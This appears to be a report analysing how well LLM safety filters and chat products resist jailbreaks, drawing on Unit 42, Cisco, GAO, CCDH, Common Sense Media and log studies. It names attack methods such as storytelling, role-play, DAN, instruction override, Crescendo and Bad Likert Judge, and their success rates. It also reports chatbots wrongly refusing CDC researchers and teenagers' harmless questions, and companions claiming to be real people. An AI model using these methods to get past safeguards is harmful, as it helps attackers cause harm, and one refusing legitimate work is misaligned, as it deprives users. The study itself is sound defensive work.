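A filter can fail by missing harmful text or by flagging harmless text. The table combines results from three sources. *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports Meta's test of its own filter on the model answers in an in-house dataset. *Safety-Flag* (2026) averaged results over several public benchmarks. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters and general-purpose models, using only clear-cut examples for content moderation.

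| Filter | Test material | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | In-house, English | 31% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | In-house, seven other languages | 57% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Public benchmarks | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | Public benchmarks | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Public benchmarks | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Clear-cut requests | 5.1% | 0.0% |
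| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Clear-cut answers | 4.2% | 0.0% |

Qwen3Guard's lead is partly due to easier material, since Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases. But it also does better than Llama Guard 4 on the same benchmarks. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores on harmful answers, which account for both misses and false alarms, with 100 as the best score. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 81.3. Llama Guard 4 scored 64.4, slightly below the older Llama Guard 3. A builder who chooses a filter because it comes from the same company as the model may be choosing a weak one.

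Reading a written policy doesn't seem to make a filter more accurate on standard material. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads such a policy, averaged 80.9 on six benchmarks of harmful answers, compared with 83.6 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model. OpenAI itself warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its filter. In a harder test in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the filter had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once, and the larger version did so for 46.3% of the texts. The advantage of gpt-oss-safeguard is that developers can use it for rules that no ready-made filter covers.

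Even a low rate of false alarms can annoy many customers. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in its test, but its true false-alarm rate could be about 1%. Suppose an assistant handles 80,000 messages a day, 80 of them harmful, and its filter misses 5% of the harmful ones and flags 1% of the rest. Each day it would block 76 harmful messages and 799 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocked messages would be harmless.

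Filters built specifically to detect jailbreaks have a worse problem, because they often flag harmless requests that are worded like jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues tested several of these filters, and each flagged more than 25% of such requests. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model that the researchers asked to judge whether prompts were harmful, caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. Personas and invented scenes are common on companion apps, so a filter that reacts to the wording would interrupt many of the conversations the app is meant to provide. The study didn't cover multi-turn attacks.

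### Unit 42's test of commercial guardrails

In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared the filters that three large, unnamed cloud platforms offer their customers. They ran the same language model on all three platforms, set every filter to its strictest level, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked in earlier research. They finished testing before March 10, 2025.

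| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that the input filter blocked | 53% | 91% | 92% |
| Harmless prompts that the input filter blocked | 0.1% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Harmful answers that the output filter missed | 5 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 6 of 14 |

Platform 2 blocked nearly as many jailbreaks as Platform 3 with far fewer false alarms, so strictness alone doesn't explain the difference. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions. Role-play accounted for most of the jailbreaks that the input filters missed on every platform, including 42 of the 51 that the researchers classified for Platform 1. (Their total for blocked prompts implies 58 misses on that platform, so the counts are slightly inconsistent.)

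For the last row, Unit 42 switched off the input filters. The model refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks on its own, leaving only 14 answers for the output filters to catch. Unit 42 warns that output filters may not reliably catch harmful content when the model's refusals fail. Fourteen answers are too few to rank the platforms, and Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells competing protection. But a filter that seems adequate because the model refuses most jailbreaks can let much more through once fine-tuning has weakened those refusals.

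### Multiplying two failure rates

If a product has an output filter, harm reaches the user when the model complies and the filter misses the answer:

P(harm) = c × m

Here c is the share of attacks the model complies with, and m is the share of the resulting harmful answers the filter misses. If the failures are independent, a model that complies with 50% of attacks and a filter that misses 10% of harmful answers together let 5% of attacks through.

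In Unit 42's tests of Platform 1, the model gave harmful answers to 14 of 123 jailbreaks, and 5 of those answers reached the user, or 4.1% of all the jailbreaks. If a builder's fine-tuning made the model answer 50% of the jailbreaks harmfully, and the same fraction of harmful answers reached the user, the figure would be 17.9%.

Builders usually take m from a benchmark, though, and the answers that their own model gives under attack may be harder to catch. Suppose half the attacks are plain and half are disguised. The model complies with 10% of the plain ones and 90% of the disguised ones, an average of 50%. The filter misses 2% of harmful answers to plain attacks and 18% of those to disguised attacks, an average of 10%. The share that gets through is now:

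P(harm) = 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.90 × 0.18 = 0.082

The averages are the same as before, but 8.2% of attacks get through instead of 5%, because disguises that work on the model also tend to work on the filter. This overlap is plausible in real products because many filters are fine-tuned chat models, and because role-play, which Unit 42 found to be the most common way past input filters, also works against models' refusals.

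Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

If the model fails on 50% of attacks and the filter fails on 10%, the share of attacks that get past both is 0.05 + 0.15ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If the failures are independent, 5% of attacks get through. The two-group example corresponds to a ρ of about 0.21. In the worst case, the model complies with every attack that the filter misses, so ρ is 1/3 and 10% of attacks get through.

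Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. To predict how combined safeguards would perform, they attacked each one separately and counted the harmful requests on which all of them failed. They then attacked the combinations. In all five combinations where the comparison could show a difference, the attack success rate was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than predicted. Separate tests can therefore overstate combined protection even when, as here, the prediction accounts for safeguards failing on the same requests. The predicted false refusal rate was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%.

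The safeguards' failures overlapped considerably, mostly because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. The experiment found no pair of safeguards that clearly shared a weakness beyond this. Builders may therefore gain little from extra layers. One Llama Guard-type filter cut attack success from 74% to 3%, and all seven layers together cut it only to 2.3%. Four of the other safeguards left the model's answer unchanged for nearly every attack prompt.

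The 3% was also specific to one attack program. Another program, which rewrote its own prompts, got past the same filter 19% of the time with one thirtieth of the search budget. A builder who puts a filter's published miss rate into the formula assumes that users will attack the way the testers did.

### Safety instructions and characters in the system prompt

A system prompt protects only as far as the model follows it. One of the seven safeguards around Vicuna was a system prompt meant to encourage refusals. On 800 attack prompts, it lowered the attack success rate only from 73.5% to 71.3%. It changed the text of almost every answer but usually did not produce a refusal. A newer model with better training might follow the prompt more often.

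OpenAI tested how well its gpt-oss models follow a developer's system prompt when a user tries to override it. In one test, the system prompt banned a certain phrase and the user tried to trick the model into outputting it. The 120-billion-parameter model avoided the phrase in 90.9% of cases and the 20-billion-parameter model in 66.1%. Both did better at keeping a password secret, at 100% and 94.6% respectively. The phrases in these tests are harmless, so the results don't measure how often the models refuse harmful requests. They do suggest that a developer who switches to a smaller model to save money may get one that follows the system prompt less reliably.

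A system prompt can also weaken refusals, as in one of FAR.AI's jailbreaks of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That prompt was written to defeat the safety training, so an ordinary character description in a companion app, which is written to entertain, should weaken refusals less.

The evidence on ordinary character descriptions in system prompts is indirect. Zhao and colleagues found that role-play fine-tuning made all three models they tested refuse less often, but fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while a character description leaves them unchanged. Unit 42's role-play prompts came from the user and included a harmful request. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a developer telling a model to stay in character before a user asks for something harmful.

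A builder can easily measure the effect of a character description in the system prompt by sending the same harmful requests to the same model with and without it. If the model answers 10 of 200 requests without the description and 40 with it, the description has raised the compliance rate by 15 percentage points. The test is worth repeating for each kind of character, because an instruction never to break character may conflict with a safety instruction in the same prompt.

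Chatbots that run on open-weight models also have a weakness that closed ones lack, because their conversation format is public, as *MetaBreak* (2025) describes.

### What model makers tell builders to add

Model makers expect builders to supply part of the protection. OpenAI says it calls the gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people will create and maintain the systems that use the models. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard only for classifying content in the background, and the ordinary gpt-oss models for talking to users. The safeguard models were generally worse than the ordinary ones at following the builder's instructions. In the phrase test, the smaller safeguard model followed them in only 43.9% of cases.

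Meta tells builders to combine Llama Guard 4 with a chat model and lets them choose whether to filter inputs, outputs or both. Unlike an input filter, an output filter lets the model respond well to an unsafe message, for instance by offering support to someone who mentions self-harm, and blocks the answer only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations but also caused more refusals. Meta says that using both adds security. It also warns that attackers may be able to bypass the filter and points builders to a separate tool for detecting such attacks.

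The filter's categories may not fit the product. Llama Guard 4 covers 14, including erotica and specialised medical, legal or financial advice. An adult fiction app would have to drop the erotica category, and a health app would probably have to drop the specialised advice category. None of the 14 clearly covers telling a lonely user that nobody likes them, so a companion app would need its own policy against such answers, which gpt-oss-safeguard could apply.

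Critics object that the makers of open-weight models rely on safeguards they can't enforce. *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction*, a late 2024 article in Transformer, notes that Meta's "safety layer" was an optional download. When Meta's researchers found that Llama 3 sometimes complied with clearly malicious prompts, they wrote that they expected that "guardrails will be added as a best practice in all deployments". Transformer called this expectation wishful thinking. It asked Meta how it enforced its terms of use, got no reply, and found no public case of enforcement.

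The Llama 4 licence lets Meta end the agreement with anyone who breaks its terms, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta first has to find out about the breach, and it can't see what happens on other people's machines. The licence also makes users solely responsible for deciding whether their use is appropriate.

This criticism is strongest for people who run the model themselves. A company that runs a chat product on its own servers can enforce its rules on everyone who uses that product, even if the model's maker can't. According to Transformer, closed models have an advantage because their developers can patch them against new jailbreaks and ban abusive users. A hosted product built on Llama or Qwen can have much the same advantage. If a new jailbreak spreads on social media, the builder can rewrite the filter's policy that day and suspend accounts that keep using the jailbreak.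 OpenAI often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks, and a builder could do the same with an open-weight model.

A banned user can still open another account or download the weights, and an attacker can test attacks on a downloaded copy of a public filter such as Llama Guard. The builder also has to install the filter and keep it up to date, and outsiders often can't tell whether the builder has done so. Research offers limited help with these problems. In a review of 120 studies of language models offered as services, Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

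## Tests of finished chat products

A test of a finished chat product measures the combined effect of the model, the system prompt and the filters. A user who attacks them may also lose their account. Such tests are slow because most products offer only a chat window, so testers often have to type every message and read every answer themselves. Testers also rarely know which model they are testing.

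### Unit 42's study of 17 products

Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* (2025) tested 17 products that offered chat or text generation, chosen from Andreessen Horowitz's list of 50 leading generative AI websites. The researchers used each product's default model, as a new customer would. The results date from November 10, 2024, so they are best read as a baseline.

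The researchers had eight goals. Five were to get harmful answers: encouragement of self-harm, malware, hateful content, help with weapons that threaten the public, and help with crime. The other three were to extract the system prompt, the model's training data, and personal information.

The tests used six single-turn strategies. DAN, short for "do anything now", is a once-famous persona that claims to have no rules. Role-play assigns the model another character, such as an unethical scientist, and storytelling puts the harmful request inside a piece of fiction. Payload smuggling hides the request in an encoding or unusual formatting. Instruction override tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The repeated-token strategy asks the model to repeat one word thousands of times, which had made some older models reproduce their training data.

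The tests also used two multi-turn strategies. Crescendo escalates gradually. Bad Likert Judge asks the model to rate how harmful various answers are, then to write examples that match the ratings.

For each strategy and goal, the researchers wrote five prompts and sent each one five times, for 25 attempts per product. They judged all 27,200 attempts by hand, but the number of distinct attacks is much smaller. Only five prompts tested storytelling about malware, for example, and five other stories might have scored quite differently.

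The researchers jailbroke every product, most of them with several strategies. The table gives success rates for the five kinds of harmful answer. Each range runs from a strategy's lowest success rate among the five kinds to its highest.

| Strategy | Messages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Storytelling | One | 52.1–73.9% |
| Role-play | One | 48.5–69.9% |
| Bad Likert Judge | Several | 45.9% on average |
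| Crescendo | Several | 43.2% on average |
| DAN | One | 7.5–9.2% |
| Repeated token | One | 0% |

Unit 42 concludes that multi-turn attacks are generally better at getting harmful answers. On average, they succeeded in 39.5% to 54.6% of attempts, depending on the goal, compared with 20.7% to 28.3% for single-turn attacks. But the single-turn average combines two very strong strategies, storytelling and role-play, with four weak ones. Those two must have produced at least 81% of the single-turn successes in getting help with crime. The repeated-token strategy, which is designed to extract training data, never produced a harmful answer. Leaving it out would raise the single-turn average for malware from 28.3% to 34%.

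Storytelling alone beat both multi-turn methods. On malware, it succeeded in 73.9% of attempts, compared with 56.7% for Bad Likert Judge and 52.5% for Crescendo. A single-turn strategy chosen at random, however, would have done worse than Crescendo. Unit 42 acknowledges that its comparison may be biased, because it tested a broad range of single-turn strategies but only the two multi-turn strategies that it had seen work best.

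Cisco's tests of open-weight models are better evidence for the effectiveness of multi-turn attacks, which succeeded far more often than single prompts. A chat user can combine the two approaches by continuing a story over several messages if it fails at first.

Unit 42 attributes DAN's low success rate to training against well-known attacks. The US Government Accountability Office later wrote, similarly, that developers have programmed systems to stop DAN, but that role-play can still succeed, particularly when combined with other techniques. Developers can train against DAN prompts because the prompts closely resemble one another, whereas stories vary much more.

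Extracting private information was much harder. Instruction override obtained the system prompt in 9.9% of attempts, Bad Likert Judge in 0.5% and Crescendo in none. The repeated-token strategy obtained training data in 2.4% of attempts, or about 10 of 425. This weakness appeared in only one product, so the strategy must have succeeded in roughly 10 of the 25 attempts on that product. An average over 17 products can make a serious weakness in one of them look negligible, and averaging could have the same effect on the rates for harmful answers.

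Unit 42 had expected the products to add robust protection to the safety training of their models, and it reads the results as evidence against this. However, it didn't test the same models outside the products, so the results don't show how much protection the products add. If, for example, storytelling works on 60% of prompts in a product but would work on 90% with the model alone, the builder's protections are inadequate but still block a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

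The study also doesn't show whether products built on open-weight models are weaker than others. Unit 42 anonymised the products to avoid giving false impressions of particular companies, so nobody else can sort the results by model or repeat the test on the same products. Unit 42's parent company has a commercial interest in the result, but later tests by organisations without such an interest support the general finding.

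### Attacks on named products

In a test reported in July 2026, Cisco researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversations around the models' restrictions. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) describes the test, based on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. This is evidence that none of the three was immune, but it does not give a success rate for any of them.

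The 88% attack success rate in the article's headline matches the highest multi-turn rate in Cisco's May 2026 report. Conley and Chang measured that rate on a version of xAI's Grok. They tested the model through an API, without a product's filters, on many kinds of harmful content. It is therefore not a rate for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or any other chat product, or for biological weapons questions in particular.

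In the May report, multi-turn attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro 73.35% of the time, about three times the rate for GPT-5.4 and more than six times the rate for Claude Opus 4.5. Single prompts succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro only 18.10% of the time. When a test of chat products reports only that one attack "worked on all three", the success rates could differ just as much, although the products' filters may narrow the differences.

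In the May report, turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on the Grok model. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* notes that the researchers found no such variation on any public benchmark or model card they reviewed. A builder who turns reasoning off to make answers faster could therefore weaken a product without changing its weights, system prompt or filters.

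Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A product can refuse experts with a legitimate reason to ask and still comply with a patient attacker, because experts, unlike the attacker, tend to ask openly.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two of the products gave information for a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two gave information for attacks on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. GAO then went further than most testers by using research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were feasible.

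The safeguards reacted in every case by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got around these measures with common techniques. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded all four products as safe. GAO says that the information was not new, but that the products combined it into workable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It doesn't reveal which product produced which plan, and the tasks differed, so its results can't be used to rank the products.

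The products in these two tests all belong to companies whose leading models are closed. The closest open-weight equivalent is a test of Moonshot's Kimi models by the security company Mindgard. In July 2026, Mindgard found that jailbreaks could get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations, according to Albanian Daily News' *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026), which carries a BBC report. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said, "Once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic." Moonshot began an internal review and said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

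Anyone can download the weights of Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot also offers the model in a free chat app. It is unclear whether Mindgard attacked the app or reached the models some other way, so the result doesn't show whether the jailbreak gets past the app's safeguards.

### Meta's test of an unreleased chatbot

Companies test their own products far more thoroughly than outsiders can, but usually keep the results private. Some of Meta's results became public because New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued the company over design choices that allegedly failed to protect children from predators. Damon McCoy, a professor at New York University, gained access to Meta's internal documents as an expert witness.

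One of the documents, dated June 6, 2025, reported how often a chatbot failed in red-teaming. Briefly's *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*, a repost of a story by Axios, gives the three rates:

| Category of test | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

A failure here is an answer that broke Meta's own content policies. McCoy testified that this happened almost two thirds of the time, which fits the first two categories better than the third. NYU Tandon, his university's engineering school, gives the figure as "up to 67%" in *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*.

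Meta replied that it had not released the product and had stopped the launch after seeing these results. If so, the red-teaming worked as intended, and the public never used the version tested. Even if the product had launched, the failure rates would be a poor estimate of how often ordinary users got harmful answers, because red-teamers choose messages they expect to cause trouble. The rates do show that a large company with its own models, safety data and testers can still build a chatbot that fails most of its safety tests shortly before a planned launch.

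The reports of the testimony don't identify the model behind the chatbot. A version of Llama is a reasonable guess, since Meta's characters ran on further-trained copies of Llama 3.1 until at least April 2025. Even if the model were confirmed to be based on Llama, the failures could have come from the original safety training, Meta's later fine-tuning or the instructions given to the chatbot. Running the same tests on the released Llama weights and on the next version of the product would help show which one was responsible.

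A New Mexico jury found against Meta in spring 2026, according to NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). The case was about the company's protection of children online, so the verdict can't be taken as a finding about this chatbot.

### Open requests for help with violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested how ten chat products respond when users directly ask for harmful help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* lists the products: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings.

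The researchers included clues to a violent motive in their requests, such as racist remarks or terms from incel forums, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They didn't use technical tricks to disguise the requests. The clues gave the products a chance to detect that a question about a place or a weapon came from a potential attacker. The information the products gave included where to buy weapons near particular locations and the layouts of schools and political offices, according to slides published by the EU's Better Internet for Kids (2026).

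Many of these questions would be harmless in another conversation, so refusing them depends on connecting them to what the user said earlier. This is a different skill from recognising an openly criminal request. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed a similar gap between openly malicious requests and neutrally framed ones.

Eight of the ten products helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more often than they helped, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its answers. Gizmodo reports that the test produced 720 answers. If these were split equally among the products, each percentage is based on 72 answers, and Meta AI refused or avoided helping in about two of them. That sample would be large enough to show that Meta AI helped more often than Claude, but not that it helped less often than Perplexity.

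This is one of the few product tests in which something is known about the models. DeepSeek's app comes from a company that publishes its weights, and Character.AI uses a mixture of open-weight and proprietary models. Both were among the eight products that usually helped, but so were ChatGPT and Gemini, which run on closed models. The test therefore doesn't support the idea that open weights made a product fail.

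The comparison between ChatGPT and My AI may be the most informative. Gizmodo calls My AI "just a ChatGPT wrapper", yet it refused most of the time, while ChatGPT helped most of the time. If both used OpenAI models, the difference must have come from the model version or from what Snapchat added around it, such as filters, but outsiders can't tell which without knowing the version Snapchat used. Either way, a product builder can apparently end up with a safer chatbot than the company that supplies its model.

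Newer models are not always safer. In another CCDH test in the same slides, on self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% of GPT-4's. GPT-5 also encouraged a follow-up 99% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. These are closed models, but the result matters to any builder who replaces a model and assumes the old safety tests still apply.

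### Failures in ordinary conversation

Child-safety groups often look for failures that occur when the user isn't trying to misuse the product. If a teenager mentions hurting themselves, the chatbot has to recognise the danger and respond with support, not a flat refusal. Attack success rates don't measure these failures, because there is no forbidden answer to extract.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, tested finished chat products with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab. Robbie Torney told a US Senate committee that the testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and covered self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, dangerous advice and mental health crises (*Testimony of Robbie Torney*, 2025).

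Common Sense Media's *Meta AI* assessed Meta's general assistant and its companion characters, including user-made ones. When testers using accounts that listed a teenage age said outright that they were harming themselves, the chatbot sometimes offered neither a safety message nor a crisis line. It agreed when a tester asked about eating a pretty flower. A companion gave more weight-loss advice to a tester who had reported a dangerously low weight.

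Companion chatbots initiated some failures themselves. They occasionally proposed taking drugs with testers, and they claimed to be real people who had seen the testers in a school hallway. Refusal training can't directly prevent this, because the user hasn't made a request to refuse. The cause is more likely to be the character's instructions or the data used to train it.

The assessment also found that testers who asked harmless questions about friendships, growing up or emotional support sometimes got the reply "Sorry, I can't help". An outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a filter sent a stock message. If a filter was responsible, retraining the model wouldn't fix the problem. Common Sense Media recommends replacing keyword filters with ones that take context into account. Its results are consistent with a keyword filter, since the product sometimes missed a non-explicit description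 of a teacher grooming a student.

Another weakness was Meta AI's memory, which stored facts about users to personalise later conversations. In one case it recorded a tester's extreme weight goals and brought them up again, but did not record that she loved her sister or liked history class. Testing the model alone would not reveal this problem, because a downloaded model has no memory of earlier conversations unless someone builds one.

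Common Sense Media concluded that no one under 18 should use Meta AI. Its assessment gives striking examples of failures but no failure rates. It covered some user-made characters, the part of Meta's products with the best-documented open-weight base. But it doesn't name the model, and it pools its findings across characters and the assistant, so readers can't attribute its examples to a particular version of Llama.

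In a second round of tests, testers used teenage accounts to send thousands of messages to four general chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that the chatbots had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but still missed signs of other mental health conditions that affect young people. Dupré's *Fundamentally Unsafe* quotes the report's finding that "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations.

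That decline occurred without anyone trying to cause it. One possible reason is that safety training data contains few long conversations. Another is that the software around a model can shorten a long conversation to fit the model's context window, which may remove an early warning sign. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would need to see the text the model received, which a chat window doesn't show.

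Ordinary conversation in a companion app probably deserves at least as much testing as jailbreaks, because few users will try a jailbreak like Bad Likert Judge, while many will talk about loneliness for hours. An app could have a very low attack success rate and still respond badly to a user who says she has stopped eating.

### What would isolate the effect of the weights

To learn how much a builder's fine-tuning weakened a product, a tester has to change only the weights. This takes four measurements, with the original weights and the builder's fine-tuned weights each tested alone and inside the product. The attack success rates below are invented.

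| | Model alone | Inside the product |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 40% | 10% |
| Builder's fine-tuned weights | 60% | 18% |

The fine-tuning made the model less safe, by 20 percentage points outside the product and by 8 inside it, but the filters and system prompt more than made up for this. An outsider who knows the base model can usually measure only two of the four rates: 40% for the original weights alone and 18% for the finished product. Comparing those two wrongly suggests that the builder made the model itself safer. The 8 points are the effect of the fine-tuned weights on a chat user, and only someone who can put the original weights into the product can measure them.

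Existing comparisons come close to this design but don't fully match it. Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI against the harms listed in a Canadian bill, and treated the consumer product and the developer's API as two separate systems built on one model. The difference between them is a reasonable estimate of what the consumer product adds. But according to the audit, an API can have its own filters, so it is only the closest observable substitute for the model.

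Open weights allow a cleaner comparison because a tester can run the model with no filter. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested two setups. The first was Moonshot's hosted version, with its filter active and reasoning on. The second was the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and reasoning off. Because the filter and the reasoning mode changed together, and given how much reasoning changed Grok's results, a difference between the setups can't be attributed to the filter. A third setup, with the official weights, reasoning on and no filter, would separate the two effects.

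The other conditions also have to match across setups, including the requests, the number of tries and the judge. The tester should use new accounts with the same stated age and clear any stored memory, or one conversation may affect the next. The tests should run close together in time, in case the builder changes the product.

Sample size is another obstacle for anyone testing by hand. With 72 answers per setup, the number CCDH's test would give if its answers were divided equally, the 8-point difference in the example would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points. With 500 answers per setup, the margin would fall to about 4 points. A builder with automated access to its own product could collect that many in an afternoon, but an outside tester using a chat window would have to type every prompt.

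## Records of what users do in real conversations

To learn how many customers will try a jailbreak, researchers have to question users or read logs of real conversations, because testing only measures how often a jailbreak works. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, at least once a week. In mid-2024, 351 of them said that a chatbot had refused them something, and about two thirds of those (231, or about 28% of those who answered) said they had tried to get it anyway.

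People tried to jailbreak the chatbot for fun, to test its limits or to get specific information, and these motives were about equally common. One person wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and another thought the chatbot had misread a harmless request. Some jailbreak attempts are thus responses to false refusals, so a builder that reduces false refusals may see fewer attempts. The figures don't show how many attempts succeeded, and people may misremember or play down what they did.

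### An analysis of 2.2 million conversations

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections of conversations. Nearly 90% of the 2.2 million conversations came from two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat (a set of ChatGPT logs). The others included chats that people had posted on the site ShareGPT and conversations from two red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON.

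The researchers identified jailbreaks by toxicity, which software scored from 0 to 1. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the assistant's text scored above 0.5, and as a failed one if only the user's did. They counted 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5% of the total.

Creo and colleagues chose this definition because intent is hard to measure in logs, but it fits the usual meaning of "jailbreak" poorly. A polite request for help with a weapon can count as normal even if the model answers it. A user who swears at the model and gets a calm reply counts as a failed jailbreaker. Adult role-play can count as a successful jailbreak even if the model never refused anything.

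For about 104,000 of the conversations, they then computed 12 measures of complexity, including length, variety of vocabulary, reading level and how far the text could be compressed. They compared the groups using Cliff's delta:

δ = P(a > b) − P(a < b)

Here a and b are the scores of two messages, each drawn at random from a different group. A δ of 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. If δ is 0.20 and there are no ties, a is higher than b 60% of the time.

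The average δ over 36 comparisons was 0.016. Only three had a magnitude above 0.15, and the largest, 0.20, was for the length of users' messages, which were longer in successful jailbreaks. Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit to how complex the attacks people write can get, and that defenders therefore don't face an endless arms race.

The toxicity labels weaken that conclusion. Suppose that only a share q of the flagged conversations are real jailbreaks and that the rest resemble ordinary ones. Then:

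δ_measured = q × δ_real

If real jailbreaks differed strongly from normal conversations, with a δ of 0.6, but made up only a quarter of the flagged group, the measured δ would be 0.15. The measures also describe only the text of individual messages, so a gradual attack made of simple questions scores as simple, as does a short prompt that took weeks to find.

Only WildChat covered enough time to show a trend. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the toxicity of the assistant's responses fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

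Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on conversations from 2026, so it is unclear whether the pattern still holds. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in that period, apparently from activity that wasn't ordinary chat. The paper's main analysis uses only data from before September 2024.

### 1,405 jailbreak prompts from online communities

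Many people who try a jailbreak copy it from someone else. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, including 1,405 jailbreaks. Of the jailbreaks, 425 came from Reddit, 469 from Discord, 509 from three prompt-sharing websites and 2 from public datasets. Reddit and Discord were the main sources until August 2023, but from September more than 75% of jailbreaks came from the websites.

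Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept refining them for more than 100 days. Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. A typical small family came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 largest averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Some Discord users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and the family containing those prompts took more than 100 days to reach Reddit. A public collection will miss prompts that users keep private.

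The researchers tested 55 prompts from the large families, and a sample from the smaller ones, on three versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families | Smaller families |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

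The rates without a jailbreak are high because many questions asked for things like legal or financial advice, which OpenAI's policy restricted but the model often gave. By November, adding an old jailbreak to a question made the model less likely to answer it. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included one of these prompts, so OpenAI had probably taught its system to recognise the prompts themselves. Slightly rewording the best prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

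The earliest of the five most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days, though it may not have worked for that long. On average, the prompts stopped being effective between the June and November versions of GPT-3.5. The assistant's toxicity in WildChat fell in June, but GPT-3.5 had become hardly any more resistant to these jailbreaks by then, so it is unclear what the WildChat trend means.

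About 90% of the jailbreak prompts on FlowGPT, the largest source, targeted GPT-3.5, but they also worked on open-weight models. For questions about illegal activity, they raised the answer rate from 6.7% to 52.6% on Vicuna and from 11.3% to 46.8% on ChatGLM, both small models from 2023. OpenAI could block these prompts for every GPT-3.5 user at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can't do that for downloaded copies.

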